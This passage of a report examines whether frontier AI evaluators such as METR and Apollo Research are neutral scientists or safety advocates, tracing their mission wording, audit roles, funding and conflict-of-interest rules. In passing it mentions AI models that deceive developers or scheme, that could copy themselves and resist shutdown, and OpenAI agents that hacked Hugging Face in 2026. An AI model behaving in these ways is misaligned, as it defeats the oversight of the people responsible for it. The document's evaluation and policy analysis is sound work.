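# Neutral scientists or safety advocates: how frontier AI evaluators describe their own role

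## Who the evaluators are and what is meant by a safety camp

Frontier AI evaluators are organizations that test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour and are separate from the companies that build them. They try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone release a pathogen, break into a computer network, or copy itself to machines its owners do not control. The best known are METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies give them early access to new models, and in 2026 the heads of METR and Apollo testified to the US Senate. Their findings are influential largely because people regard them as independent science. But several of these organizations grew out of a circle of researchers and donors who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which makes it harder to tell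 whether they are neutral scientists, one side in a policy dispute, or some of both.

### What an evaluation is and why outsiders do it

In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, the founder of METR, described how testers design an evaluation. They first write a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and then list what the AI would have to do for the story to come true. To spread across the internet, for example, a model would have to find computers large enough to run on, perhaps by paying criminals for server time while a government tried to stop it. Testers can't let a model hire real criminals, so they build a harmless task that requires similar skills and can be run many times, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. A benchmark, by contrast, is usually a fixed set of questions, often written with no particular danger in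 mind.

Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) describes how METR's researchers search for the most effective prompts and give the model useful tools and extra training in the skills being tested. If it still fails badly, they conclude that it is probably safe to release in that one respect. Barnes conceded to Filan that she had no systematic way to rule out that an untried trick would reveal much more ability.

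So a test result involves a good deal of judgement. Someone chose which catastrophe to test for, how hard to make the tasks and what score should count as alarming. These choices can go wrong in odd ways. For example, an engineer from Anthropic, a leading AI company, scored zero on one of METR's tasks because they spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. A tester's convictions could also influence these choices, so testers' loyalties matter even when the scores are calculated correctly.

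Companies bring in outside evaluators to confirm their safety claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise they lack, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. Governments and ordinary readers mostly don't want to have to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares AI with industries where independent auditors read confidential information and publish conclusions that even outsiders who distrust the company can rely on. A piece in Fortune (2026) adds insurers to the groups that want outside evaluation, since they currently have no trusted third party to tell them how large a catastrophic risk is.

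An audit is an examination against a set standard, with guaranteed access and a duty to report. Most AI evaluations fall short of this, since evaluators usually test what a company chooses to show them. Evaluators therefore depend on companies for access, and "you have to stay on their good side," as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

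### The organizations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years working on safety and forecasting there. According to Henshall, she left because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations and because, as one of the most openly critical employees, she expected to be more effective "advocating for safety practices from the outside." She started the group as ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. METR says it announced its plan to separate in September 2023 and became independent under its new name on 4 December 2023. A week after announcing the plan, the group published its case for responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance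 to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability. The group was therefore both measuring models and making recommendations before it became a separate organization.

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023. Its founders had a narrower worry, that a model might deceive its developers by appearing to share their aims while secretly pursuing others. In its launch statement, Apollo Research (2023) offered to serve as an external auditor for AI companies and to help policymakers draft auditing regulations. It also planned to demonstrate model failures publicly to help lawmakers and the public understand the danger. Its start-up funding included a $1,535,480 grant that Open Philanthropy (2023), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, recommended in June 2023. Apollo later reported in *About Apollo* that it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in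 2024. It has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter binds it to a stated public purpose, and it sells a tool for monitoring AI agents.

The UK government set up its own testing body in 2023. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). METR, then called ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's early partners. In a post on how to run third-party tests, UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

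Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also dates from late 2023, shortly after President Biden ordered the agency to write guidelines for testing AI. Elham Tabassi, then its chief technology officer, told Henshall in early 2024 that the agency would not pretend to have all the answers.

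Other testers specialize. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts, tests whether models can help with dangerous work in biology. EquiStamp, a company, builds and runs tests to order. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, and that to build it he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

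### Two camps that both worry about AI

People who study the harms of AI have long divided into two groups. Those in AI ethics focus on harm that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and on who has the power to deploy them. Those in AI safety focus on the risk of losing control of very capable systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. The safety camp is the people, funders and institutions concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, supplied much of the camp's early money and staff.

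In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords with help from a language model, and mapped co-authorship. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. The divide is real on this evidence, but the 83% figure probably makes it look sharper than it is, because 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers. The sample also leaves out preprints and technical reports, where evaluators publish much of their work.

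The dispute behind the numbers has two main arguments, which Roytburg and Miller call distraction and scoping. The distraction argument is that worry about improbable future disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, many of them in marginalized groups. The scoping argument, directed at the other side, is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for an engineer to build into a system.

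A reader who accepts the distraction argument has a reason to discount an evaluator's report before reading it. If METR finds that a model has become better at working without supervision, the reader may think that METR measured this because of a prior belief about catastrophe, even if the result is correct. Some in the industry have taken a similar view. Henshall noted in 2024 that the leaders of Meta and Cohere, another AI company, thought the risks METR tests for were far-fetched.

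Evaluators can look like campaigners to some critics, but the safety camp doesn't always trust them either. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture and an advocate of an international ban on the largest models, warned Henshall that METR and others could be complicit in "safetywashing", meaning that they lend respectability to dangerous development with tests that cannot yet guarantee anything. Barnes partly agreed. She said it would be best to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the risks better, but defended testing as a practical improvement while no such halt was in sight.

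### Three senses of membership

Whether an evaluator "belongs" to the safety camp has no single answer, because people use the word for at least three different things:

- **Shared concern:** the organization, or its leadership, believes that AI may cause a catastrophe.
- **Shared network:** its money, staff or board come from the same circle of funders and institutions.
- **Shared campaign:** it presses for the laws, rules or decisions that the camp wants.

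Ties to the AI safety network, concern about catastrophe and campaigning for regulation often go together, but an organization can have one without the others. Imagine a small testing firm called Larkfield. A foundation that funds AI safety provides most of its money, and half its engineers met at effective altruism conferences. Its director thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown, took the money because it was available, and has never commented on legislation. Larkfield has the network but not the concern or the campaign. Now suppose a new director takes over who is very worried about runaway AI. She returns the grant, funds the firm with fees from insurers, recruits from banks and still keeps out of politics. After a few years, Larkfield has only the concern. A musicians' union that lobbies for strict licensing of AI developers, purely to protect its members' copyright, would share only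 the campaign with the safety camp.

Network ties, beliefs and advocacy each require different evidence. A grant record can establish a network tie, but it cannot show what the grantee's director believes, and neither a tie nor a belief proves that she is lobbying. Advocacy means a public effort to get a particular law, rule or decision adopted, so showing it requires evidence of that effort.

### Pielke's four roles for scientists

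Whether an organization belongs to a camp is separate from how it uses its expertise. The usual vocabulary for the latter comes from Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who wrote *The Honest Broker* (2007). He describes four ideal types of expert. According to a review in American Scientist, one axis of his scheme is the expert's idea of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, politics is a contest of interests that scientists join like anyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the choices and leave others to decide. The second axis is the expert's idea of how science relates to society, particularly whether researchers should keep their distance from the people who use their work.

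Pielke's later newsletter series *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarizes the definitions. The pure scientist does research and prefers not to engage with policy; Pielke doubts that anyone remains one for long, since funders expect relevance. The science arbiter answers decision makers' questions that scientific methods can settle. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or widen the choices, much as a travel website lists possible flights without telling anyone where to go.

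Pielke (2007) criticizes stealth issue advocates, who push for an outcome while posing as pure scientists or arbiters, but he does not treat advocacy itself as a fault. In the book's closing chapter, he warns that when science simply lines up with existing political positions, politics overshadows it.

Applied to evaluators, the roles would show in public behaviour roughly as follows.

| Role | What an evaluator in this role would do in public |
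|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publish methods and measurements, and decline to advise on what should follow |
| Science arbiter | Answer a question that a company or ministry has put, such as whether a model passes a stated danger threshold, and stop there |
| Issue advocate | Back a named bill, or call on a company to withhold a model |
| Honest broker | Set out several responses to a finding, with the costs of each, including responses its own staff dislike |
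| Stealth advocate | Claim to be only measuring, while choosing tests, headlines or timing to help one outcome |

*Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis, describes an honest broker as someone with no stake or stated interest in the outcome. An organization whose founders fear catastrophe could hardly qualify under that definition. Pielke's own definition is less strict and requires only a commitment to making the range of options clear. He accepts that every expert has biases, and for that reason thinks committees do the job better than individuals. His definition seems more useful here, because under the stricter one a shared concern about catastrophe would be enough to disqualify evaluators, whatever they do in practice.

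### Rejecting, accepting and playing down

An evaluator can reject the safety camp, accept that it belongs there, or play down the connection, and its writing would differ in each case.

A statement counts as a rejection only if it explicitly denies something specific. If Larkfield's director told a parliamentary committee "we take no position on legislation", she would be rejecting the shared campaign. She would not be addressing the firm's donors or her own fears, so her statement would not amount to a break with the whole camp.

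An organization accepts a description of itself when it affirms it in its own words. Apollo Research's launch statement is a fair example for shared concern, since it calls deception a crucial part of many catastrophic scenarios. The statement also names Apollo's fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism. This discloses a tie to the network but falls a little short of professing loyalty to it. Apollo's offer to help draft auditing rules comes closer to campaigning, though technical help with the rules is still some way from lobbying for their passage.

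Playing down a tie is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is partly an omission. Another document must show the tie, and the text in question must omit or soften it where a reader would reasonably look for it. A funding page that leaves out the largest donor would meet the test, as would testimony on a bill from a witness who does not mention having helped to write it, but a technical appendix that does not mention the founder's politics would not. Wording that grows vaguer over the years is weaker evidence, since organizations also rewrite their pages when their work changes.

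Even direct speech can be hard to classify. In their 2024 conversation, Filan, who counted himself among the people worried about existential risk from AI, suggested that being "ideologues" might help this group notice things that other researchers overlook. Barnes replied that she didn't know, and that they were definitely not the only people doing good machine-learning science. She did not say whether she counted herself as part of the group. On its own, her reply might be read as playing down a connection to it, but in the same interview she said that METR is actually interested in whether an AI could cause catastrophic harm.

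## What the organizations say they are

### METR's mission

On its website in November 2026, METR described itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It investigates whether their developers are "on track to lose control of them." Its stated mission is to find and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks this creates and how well countermeasures work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes."

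Part of METR's self-description covers work that anyone could check. It publishes measurements, investigates incidents, and works with companies that give it access to their models. Other parts are beliefs about the future. METR thinks that AI will probably be able to do most of what humans can do at some point, and that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with theirs. It adds that most people don't want this, but that it could still happen if decision-makers don't see the danger or fail to coordinate. METR concludes that the world needs early warnings, ways to verify what developers are doing about risk, and independent institutions to analyse the evidence.

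METR's test results are relevant to these beliefs but don't settle them. The results can show that a new model completes longer tasks than last year's, but not that future models will have goals of their own and pursue them against human wishes. A reader can therefore accept the results and still reject the beliefs.

An organization isn't partisan just because its work starts from a danger. Seismological institutes exist largely because earthquakes kill people, and nobody distrusts their readings for that reason. But everyone agrees that earthquakes happen, whereas the safety camp and its critics disagree about whether losing control of AI is a serious possibility. By organizing its work around that possibility, METR has taken the position that the question deserves an institute, but it hasn't committed to an answer, which could in principle be that developers are firmly in control.

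METR also promises impartiality, in the sense of treating companies fairly. In its statement on conflicts of interest, it says its highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially. It doesn't claim to be neutral between people who fear a loss of control and people who find the idea far-fetched, and it could hardly do so given the rest of its mission statement.

### How METR's wording changed

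In early 2024, soon after it became independent, METR said on its home page that it assessed whether cutting-edge AI systems "could pose catastrophic risks to society." It thought it "very plausible" that AI systems could end up with goals at odds with a thriving civilization. If such systems could also copy themselves and resist being shut down, METR saw no obvious upper limit on the damage.

In a disclaimer on the same page, METR said that it did not argue for "faster" or "slower" AI progress and aimed only to assess risks accurately, so that people could use AI when it was clearly safe. But it also wrote that if an AI carried a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it." This is a position on who should decide, and it is compatible with the disclaimer, which covered only the pace of AI progress. METR also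 considered proposing voluntary safety standards and certifying companies that followed them.

By November 2026, METR's mission text no longer included any of this. METR now describes its policy work there mostly as history, saying that it "prototyped" the idea behind responsible scaling policies and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. On its *Careers* page, METR states more directly that it helped propose these policies, and describes them as a type of governance.

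METR's language about danger has become a little milder. In 2024, it saw "reasons to expect" that AI systems would develop goal-directed behaviour. It now says that such behaviour "may emerge", and it has dropped the words "very plausible". But METR has become more specific about what it fears. EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* preserves an early description in which METR wanted humanity to be "informed before developing transformative AI systems", which could cover almost any risk. By autumn 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. Its focus had also moved from AI systems to the people building them. Companies would probably be less willing to hear that they are losing control than that their models have dangerous abilities.

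METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI would probably do one day. It has since removed that item, explaining in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

The word "safety" has also nearly disappeared from METR's mission page. In 2024 METR had a section on safety standards, but the current page uses the word only in the name of a government consortium METR belongs to. METR still says in the page's first sentence that it worries about losing control of AI, so it is not hiding the concern it shares with safety advocates. The plainer vocabulary may suit a wider audience, since METR now describes itself on its home page as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI.

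### The title METR declined

By 2024, some people were unsure whether METR audited AI companies or planned to. METR responded in a post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability." Bloom (2024) attributes the post to Barnes in *METR (org)*, an index page on a forum for AI safety researchers.

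The denial covered the group's best-known work at the time, its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR called these informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and explained why they fell short:

- **Confidentiality:** METR did the work under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.
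- **Effect on release:** nobody had a formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy the models.
- **Access:** METR could not examine the models well enough for a proper evaluation.

On access, METR quoted OpenAI's system card, the document in which a company describes a model and its testing. OpenAI had let the testers use several early versions of GPT-4, but the testers could not fine-tune these versions (train them further on particular tasks) and never had the final one. The final version was better at solving some problems and could handle longer texts, and weakness in these areas had helped limit the earlier versions' ability to seek power. OpenAI concluded that the testers would need to work with the final model and do their own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" about its dangerous abilities.

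METR lacked the guaranteed access and the duty to report that an audit requires, and in 2024 the methods for testing AI were too immature to provide a set standard. METR said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed at this. It wanted to design test procedures for governments, AI companies and other outside groups to use, though a team at METR might use them too.

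METR turned down the title of auditor because its work so far had not earned it, but it did not object to auditing in principle and left open whether later work might earn the title. It was talking to AI companies about serving as a third-party evaluator, and said its decision would depend partly on whether governments required companies to give access, whether governments preferred to do the testing themselves, and whether METR could hire enough people without neglecting its research. It also said it would be happy for others to take on the work.

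### How close METR has come since then

METR now does a good deal of work that resembles auditing. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, lists the first external review of a company's own risk report in October 2025 and four more by November 2026, all of them about Anthropic's reports. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6.

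METR's review of May 2026 is an example of the new role. In its report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. Financial auditors similarly check whether a company's records support its claims, which can be true even if the records are poor.

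METR has also investigated an incident from summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026). METR had published its ideas about such investigations in July, including what outsiders should ask, what access they would need and how they should share their findings.

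METR then had a longer engagement with Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

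Confidentiality has eased most visibly of the obstacles METR named in 2024. METR now publishes its conclusions even when they embarrass the company it evaluated. But Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up.

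METR has much deeper access than it had with GPT-4, but it still needs the companies' consent. Two outside experts said in Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's permission had examined the Hugging Face incident. They wanted a federal body that had the authority to compel documents and testimony and could then work with groups like METR.

The effect on deployment shows less sign of change. The May review came out after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it could inform the public but not that release. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5, and those results come early enough to affect the release, but they do not by themselves oblige a company to act. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot assessment of four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to provide "robust accountability."

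METR calls its recent work external review, independent assessment and investigation. These terms seem about right, because METR does much of an auditor's work without an auditor's powers. It has described its older work less carefully. Its website now lists the GPT-4 and Claude tests of March 2023 under "Risk Assessment", together with the reviews and the incident investigation. A visitor who hadn't read the 2024 post could easily think the tests were more than informal pilots.

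### Apollo's language

In 2023, Apollo Research offered to act as an external auditor, a role that METR declined a year later. Apollo's launch statement was also fairly open about wanting to shift the burden of proof. Apollo wrote that the AI safety community had so far had to show that models were dangerous, and it wanted AI companies to have to show that their models were not, as happens in medicine and aviation. It hoped its public demonstrations would help bring this about.

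Apollo also promised in 2023 that if the best tools it could develop still proved inadequate for checking potentially dangerous models, it would make this widely known and argue for preventing the development and deployment of such models. This commitment to advocacy is unusual, since a financial auditor who can't reach an opinion normally just says so. In autumn 2026, Apollo Research reported that its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, which is close to the situation Apollo had described in its promise.

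Apollo Research has continued to use the language of AI safety when recruiting. In a hiring notice on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of 2025, it added "AI Safety evals" in brackets after its name. It told applicants that it valued truth-seeking and decided for itself what to research and publish. One of the jobs was for a specialist in Washington who would handle relations with the US intelligence community.

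Apollo sounds more like a technology supplier on its own website. Its goal, according to its About page, is to "secure" frontier AI systems, and it calls its monitoring product a security tool. The UK institute made a similar change when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. But Apollo's underlying concern is the same as in 2023. On its home page in December 2026, it gives its aim as "reducing the risk of misaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It is particularly concerned with scheming, its current term for the kind of deception that worried its founders.

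Apollo now claims a larger role in policy than it once did. In 2023 it offered technical expertise to people drafting regulations. It now says it enables "effective regulation" and establishes standards. The history on its About page describes 2025 as the year it moved from identifying risks to shaping how the world addresses them. A pure scientist or science arbiter would be surprising as the source of such a boast, though an honest broker might also want to be influential.

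The word "auditor" appears on neither page. Apollo now writes about embedded evaluations, in which outside testers have deep, lasting access inside an AI company. In November 2026 it published principles for them, under which testers would assess specific claims and report publicly. This is close to auditing. But Apollo's home page also carries praise from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says he is glad that OpenAI works with Apollo. A financial auditor would look odd advertising itself with praise from a company it audits, though this is ordinary marketing for a research partner or a software supplier. Apollo, now a public benefit corporation, is both of these as well as an evaluator.

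### A security lab and a campaign for auditing

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, does similar work but describes it differently. It tests whether AI models could help someone carry out cyberattacks. It calls itself the "first frontier security lab" and describes its mission as protecting the world as AI systems become more capable. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the company warns about systems that can discover software exploits, evade defences or even run cyber operations on their own, and says these risks are not hypothetical. Its emphasis on defences, rather than the evidence METR promises, suits a business that sells protection. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from investors and already had millions in annual revenue.

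Irregular calls its work "security", so someone looking for the safety camp by its vocabulary would probably miss it. Open Philanthropy, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, recommended a $6.8 million grant to the company under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. That grant ties Irregular to the safety network, whatever its founders think about runaway AI. An organization's choice between "security" and "safety" is therefore not enough to show whether it belongs to the safety camp or is a campaigner.

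The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is more open about wanting to change policy. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) described AVERI as advocating independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that wants to make such audits effective and universal. He defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information.

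AVERI mostly wants to create the conditions for others to carry out audits. It plans some pilot audits, but Brundage writes that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". Under the heading "Policy and advocacy", he mentions insurance prices that take auditing into account, government purchasing rules that require audits, and legal protection for auditors who find things companies don't want to hear. He names the policy first and then explains what research it needs, whereas evaluators usually leave readers to infer how their research might serve a policy.

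Brundage also tries to separate the policy from the safety camp's beliefs. He notes that electricity and the internet each led to industries that manage their risks, and that "doomers" did not create those industries. He argues that AI should have ordinary outside scrutiny if it is an ordinary technology, and that the case is stronger if it is more dangerous than that. Readers can accept this argument without believing in catastrophe, although Brundage hopes that AVERI will help prevent some very bad outcomes. The argument's weakness is that people who agree on auditing in general may disagree about what auditors should look for. Someone worried about biased hiring software would want different tests, and probably different auditors, from someone worried about scheming.

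### The labels they use

Outsiders often use labels that the organizations themselves avoid. The Indian Express calls METR "an independent AI safety research organisation" in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and KSL's report calls it an "independent monitoring group". In a 2026 job advertisement, METR calls itself a "nonprofit research organization", a label that doesn't mention safety. The table compares the terms each organization has used for itself.

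| Label | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | "Nonprofit research organization" | Yes, in its name | A "lab" with research platforms | "Research institute" and "think tank" |
| Evaluator | Has "evaluation" in its name | "Evals research organization" in 2023; now promotes embedded evaluations | Says that it tests models, but prefers the word "security" | Has "evaluation" in its name; a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum |
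| Auditor | Declined the title in 2024 | Planned to be one in 2023; word absent from its main pages in 2026 | Not in its mission text | Not "exactly", apart from pilot projects |
| Safety organization | Not in its 2026 mission text | "AI Safety evals" in a 2025 hiring notice | "Security" instead | Not in its launch post |
| Company | No, a nonprofit | Yes, a public benefit corporation | Yes, with investors and revenue | No, a nonprofit |

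## Who pays the evaluators and what money they refuse

METR, a nonprofit, refuses payment from AI developers for its assessments and depends on donors, while Apollo Research, a company, asks developers for a market-rate fee. Both policies are meant to limit conflicts of interest, but each leaves some in place.

### METR's donors

METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. In October 2024 it backed Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, with about $38 million. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

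METR has since raised money much faster. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about four times its share of the Audacious award. These are promises, which donors may pay out over several years. A heading in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* gives "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which assumes that METR would raise as much again in the next six months.

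METR needs much of this money for salaries. It takes no money from the AI companies, but it competes with them for researchers, so the steep rise in their pay affects how much it has to ask donors for. METR has told donors that its fundraising limits its hiring. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that even after the successful months of 2026, Barnes said METR was struggling to find enough researchers.

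METR names many of its supporters on its website. Some belong to the safety camp's network. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in effective altruism, pool money from many donors. Other supporters are foundations with much wider interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. METR also thanks individuals, including Dylan Field, a co-founder of the software company Figma, and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

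METR's funding therefore ties it to the safety network, but not only to that network. We can't tell how strong the tie is, because METR names funders without giving amounts. A list with five safety funders and five general foundations could describe an organization that gets 90% of its income from either group. The list is also incomplete, since it ends with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public. This may only mean that some donors want privacy or that METR doesn't discuss grants it is still negotiating, but readers can't assume that the website names every large donor.

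METR also receives public money. The UK AI Security Institute supports it, and the European AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI, has contracted it to help work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR says this contract provides a small part of its income. Public money makes METR less dependent on private donors, but a regulator that pays for advice on loss of control has presumably already decided that the subject deserves attention.

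METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard. METR wants to serve the public, but it can do so only if its donors fund it.

### What METR turns down

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In its *Featured Research*, METR adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include reviews of companies' own reports and tests of new models. According to its conflict of interest policy, quoted by Protos, METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR also commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing any remaining conflicts in the report concerned.

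METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. The companies normally charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word, and METR describes the free tokens it gets as "significant". Some free use is part of the job, since METR has to run a model to test it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to pay for them or do less. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the arrangement as free computing credits in exchange for helping to test the companies' models, which makes it sound more like a trade than METR's own account does. While fundraising in 2025, METR acknowledged that free access was an example of a conflicting incentive.

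METR's policy on gifts from AI company employees has become stricter. In 2025 it was open to such gifts as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, if METR had raised $20 million in a year, almost $10 million could have come from people whose savings were tied up in the companies it assessed. By 2026 METR refused all such gifts, stating in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees."

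The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a fund that handles their donations. Without those words, an engineer at an AI company could get around the rule by asking such a fund to send METR the money. The stricter rule has become more useful as AI companies have grown more valuable. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and sales of company shares are giving employees more cash to donate. Without the rule, METR could easily have come to rely on donations from the staff of a company whose safety claims it reviews.

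METR's donation rule, as worded, covers employees but not investors, and it doesn't clearly cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR also probably has to rely on small donors to read the rule and follow it, because it recommends that most donors use the website every.org, which passes their gifts on in batches.

### Whether METR took Open Philanthropy money

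METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center, received two grants that appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, one of $265,000 and one of $1,250,000, for a total of $1,515,000. The larger was a two-year grant from November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy advised it on grants. METR, then called ARC Evals, was part of the center for about the first year of the larger grant.

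Both grants were for general support, so the center could spend the money on any of its work. In describing the larger grant, Good Ventures mentions only the center's research on aligning AI with human interests. Some of the money may have paid for ARC Evals, but the grant records don't show how much, if any.

METR's own case is less clear. METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) among its supporters. That omission would count as playing down a tie only if another document showed that the funder had given METR money. The grants to the Alignment Research Center don't show this, because they predate METR's independence. The omission also doesn't prove that METR never received such money, because the list is incomplete and a pooled fund can include money from donors METR doesn't name.

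Even if the center had spent all $1,515,000 on ARC Evals, this would be only about 2% of the commitments METR announced in August 2026. The early money may still have mattered more than its size suggests, since a new team with no track record has fewer potential funders. The funding is evidence that METR developed within the safety network, but much weaker evidence that METR depends on Moskovitz's foundation now.

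### Apollo's fee

Open Philanthropy also funded Apollo directly. After a startup grant in June 2023, it recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to about $3.7 million. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, Open Philanthropy's description of the first grant, mentions that Apollo planned research on AI governance as well as tests for deceptive models, so the funder knew it was paying for policy work.

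Unlike METR, Apollo Research thinks the companies it tests should pay for the tests. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo writes that it wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries, in which evaluators earn a fair income from their work. It therefore generally asks for a fee at fair market value. It presents this as the right arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

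Apollo's conflict of interest policy sets four limits on these arrangements:

- Apollo won't accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It won't take other grants or investments from an organization that it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation must stay out of that evaluation.
- It won't accept work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research or results.

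The second limit makes the market-rate fee more important. If a company could pay double the usual price or add a research grant, the extra money would work much like a gift. Apollo makes it harder for a company to buy goodwill by insisting on an ordinary price and refusing side payments.

Even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an evaluator can still want another contract. Accountants and credit rating agencies have long had this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and many critics think the agencies gave generous ratings partly to keep the business. Banks didn't have to make the fee depend on a good rating, because they could take their next security to a competitor. Apollo says it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, which competition for clients could start.

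### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

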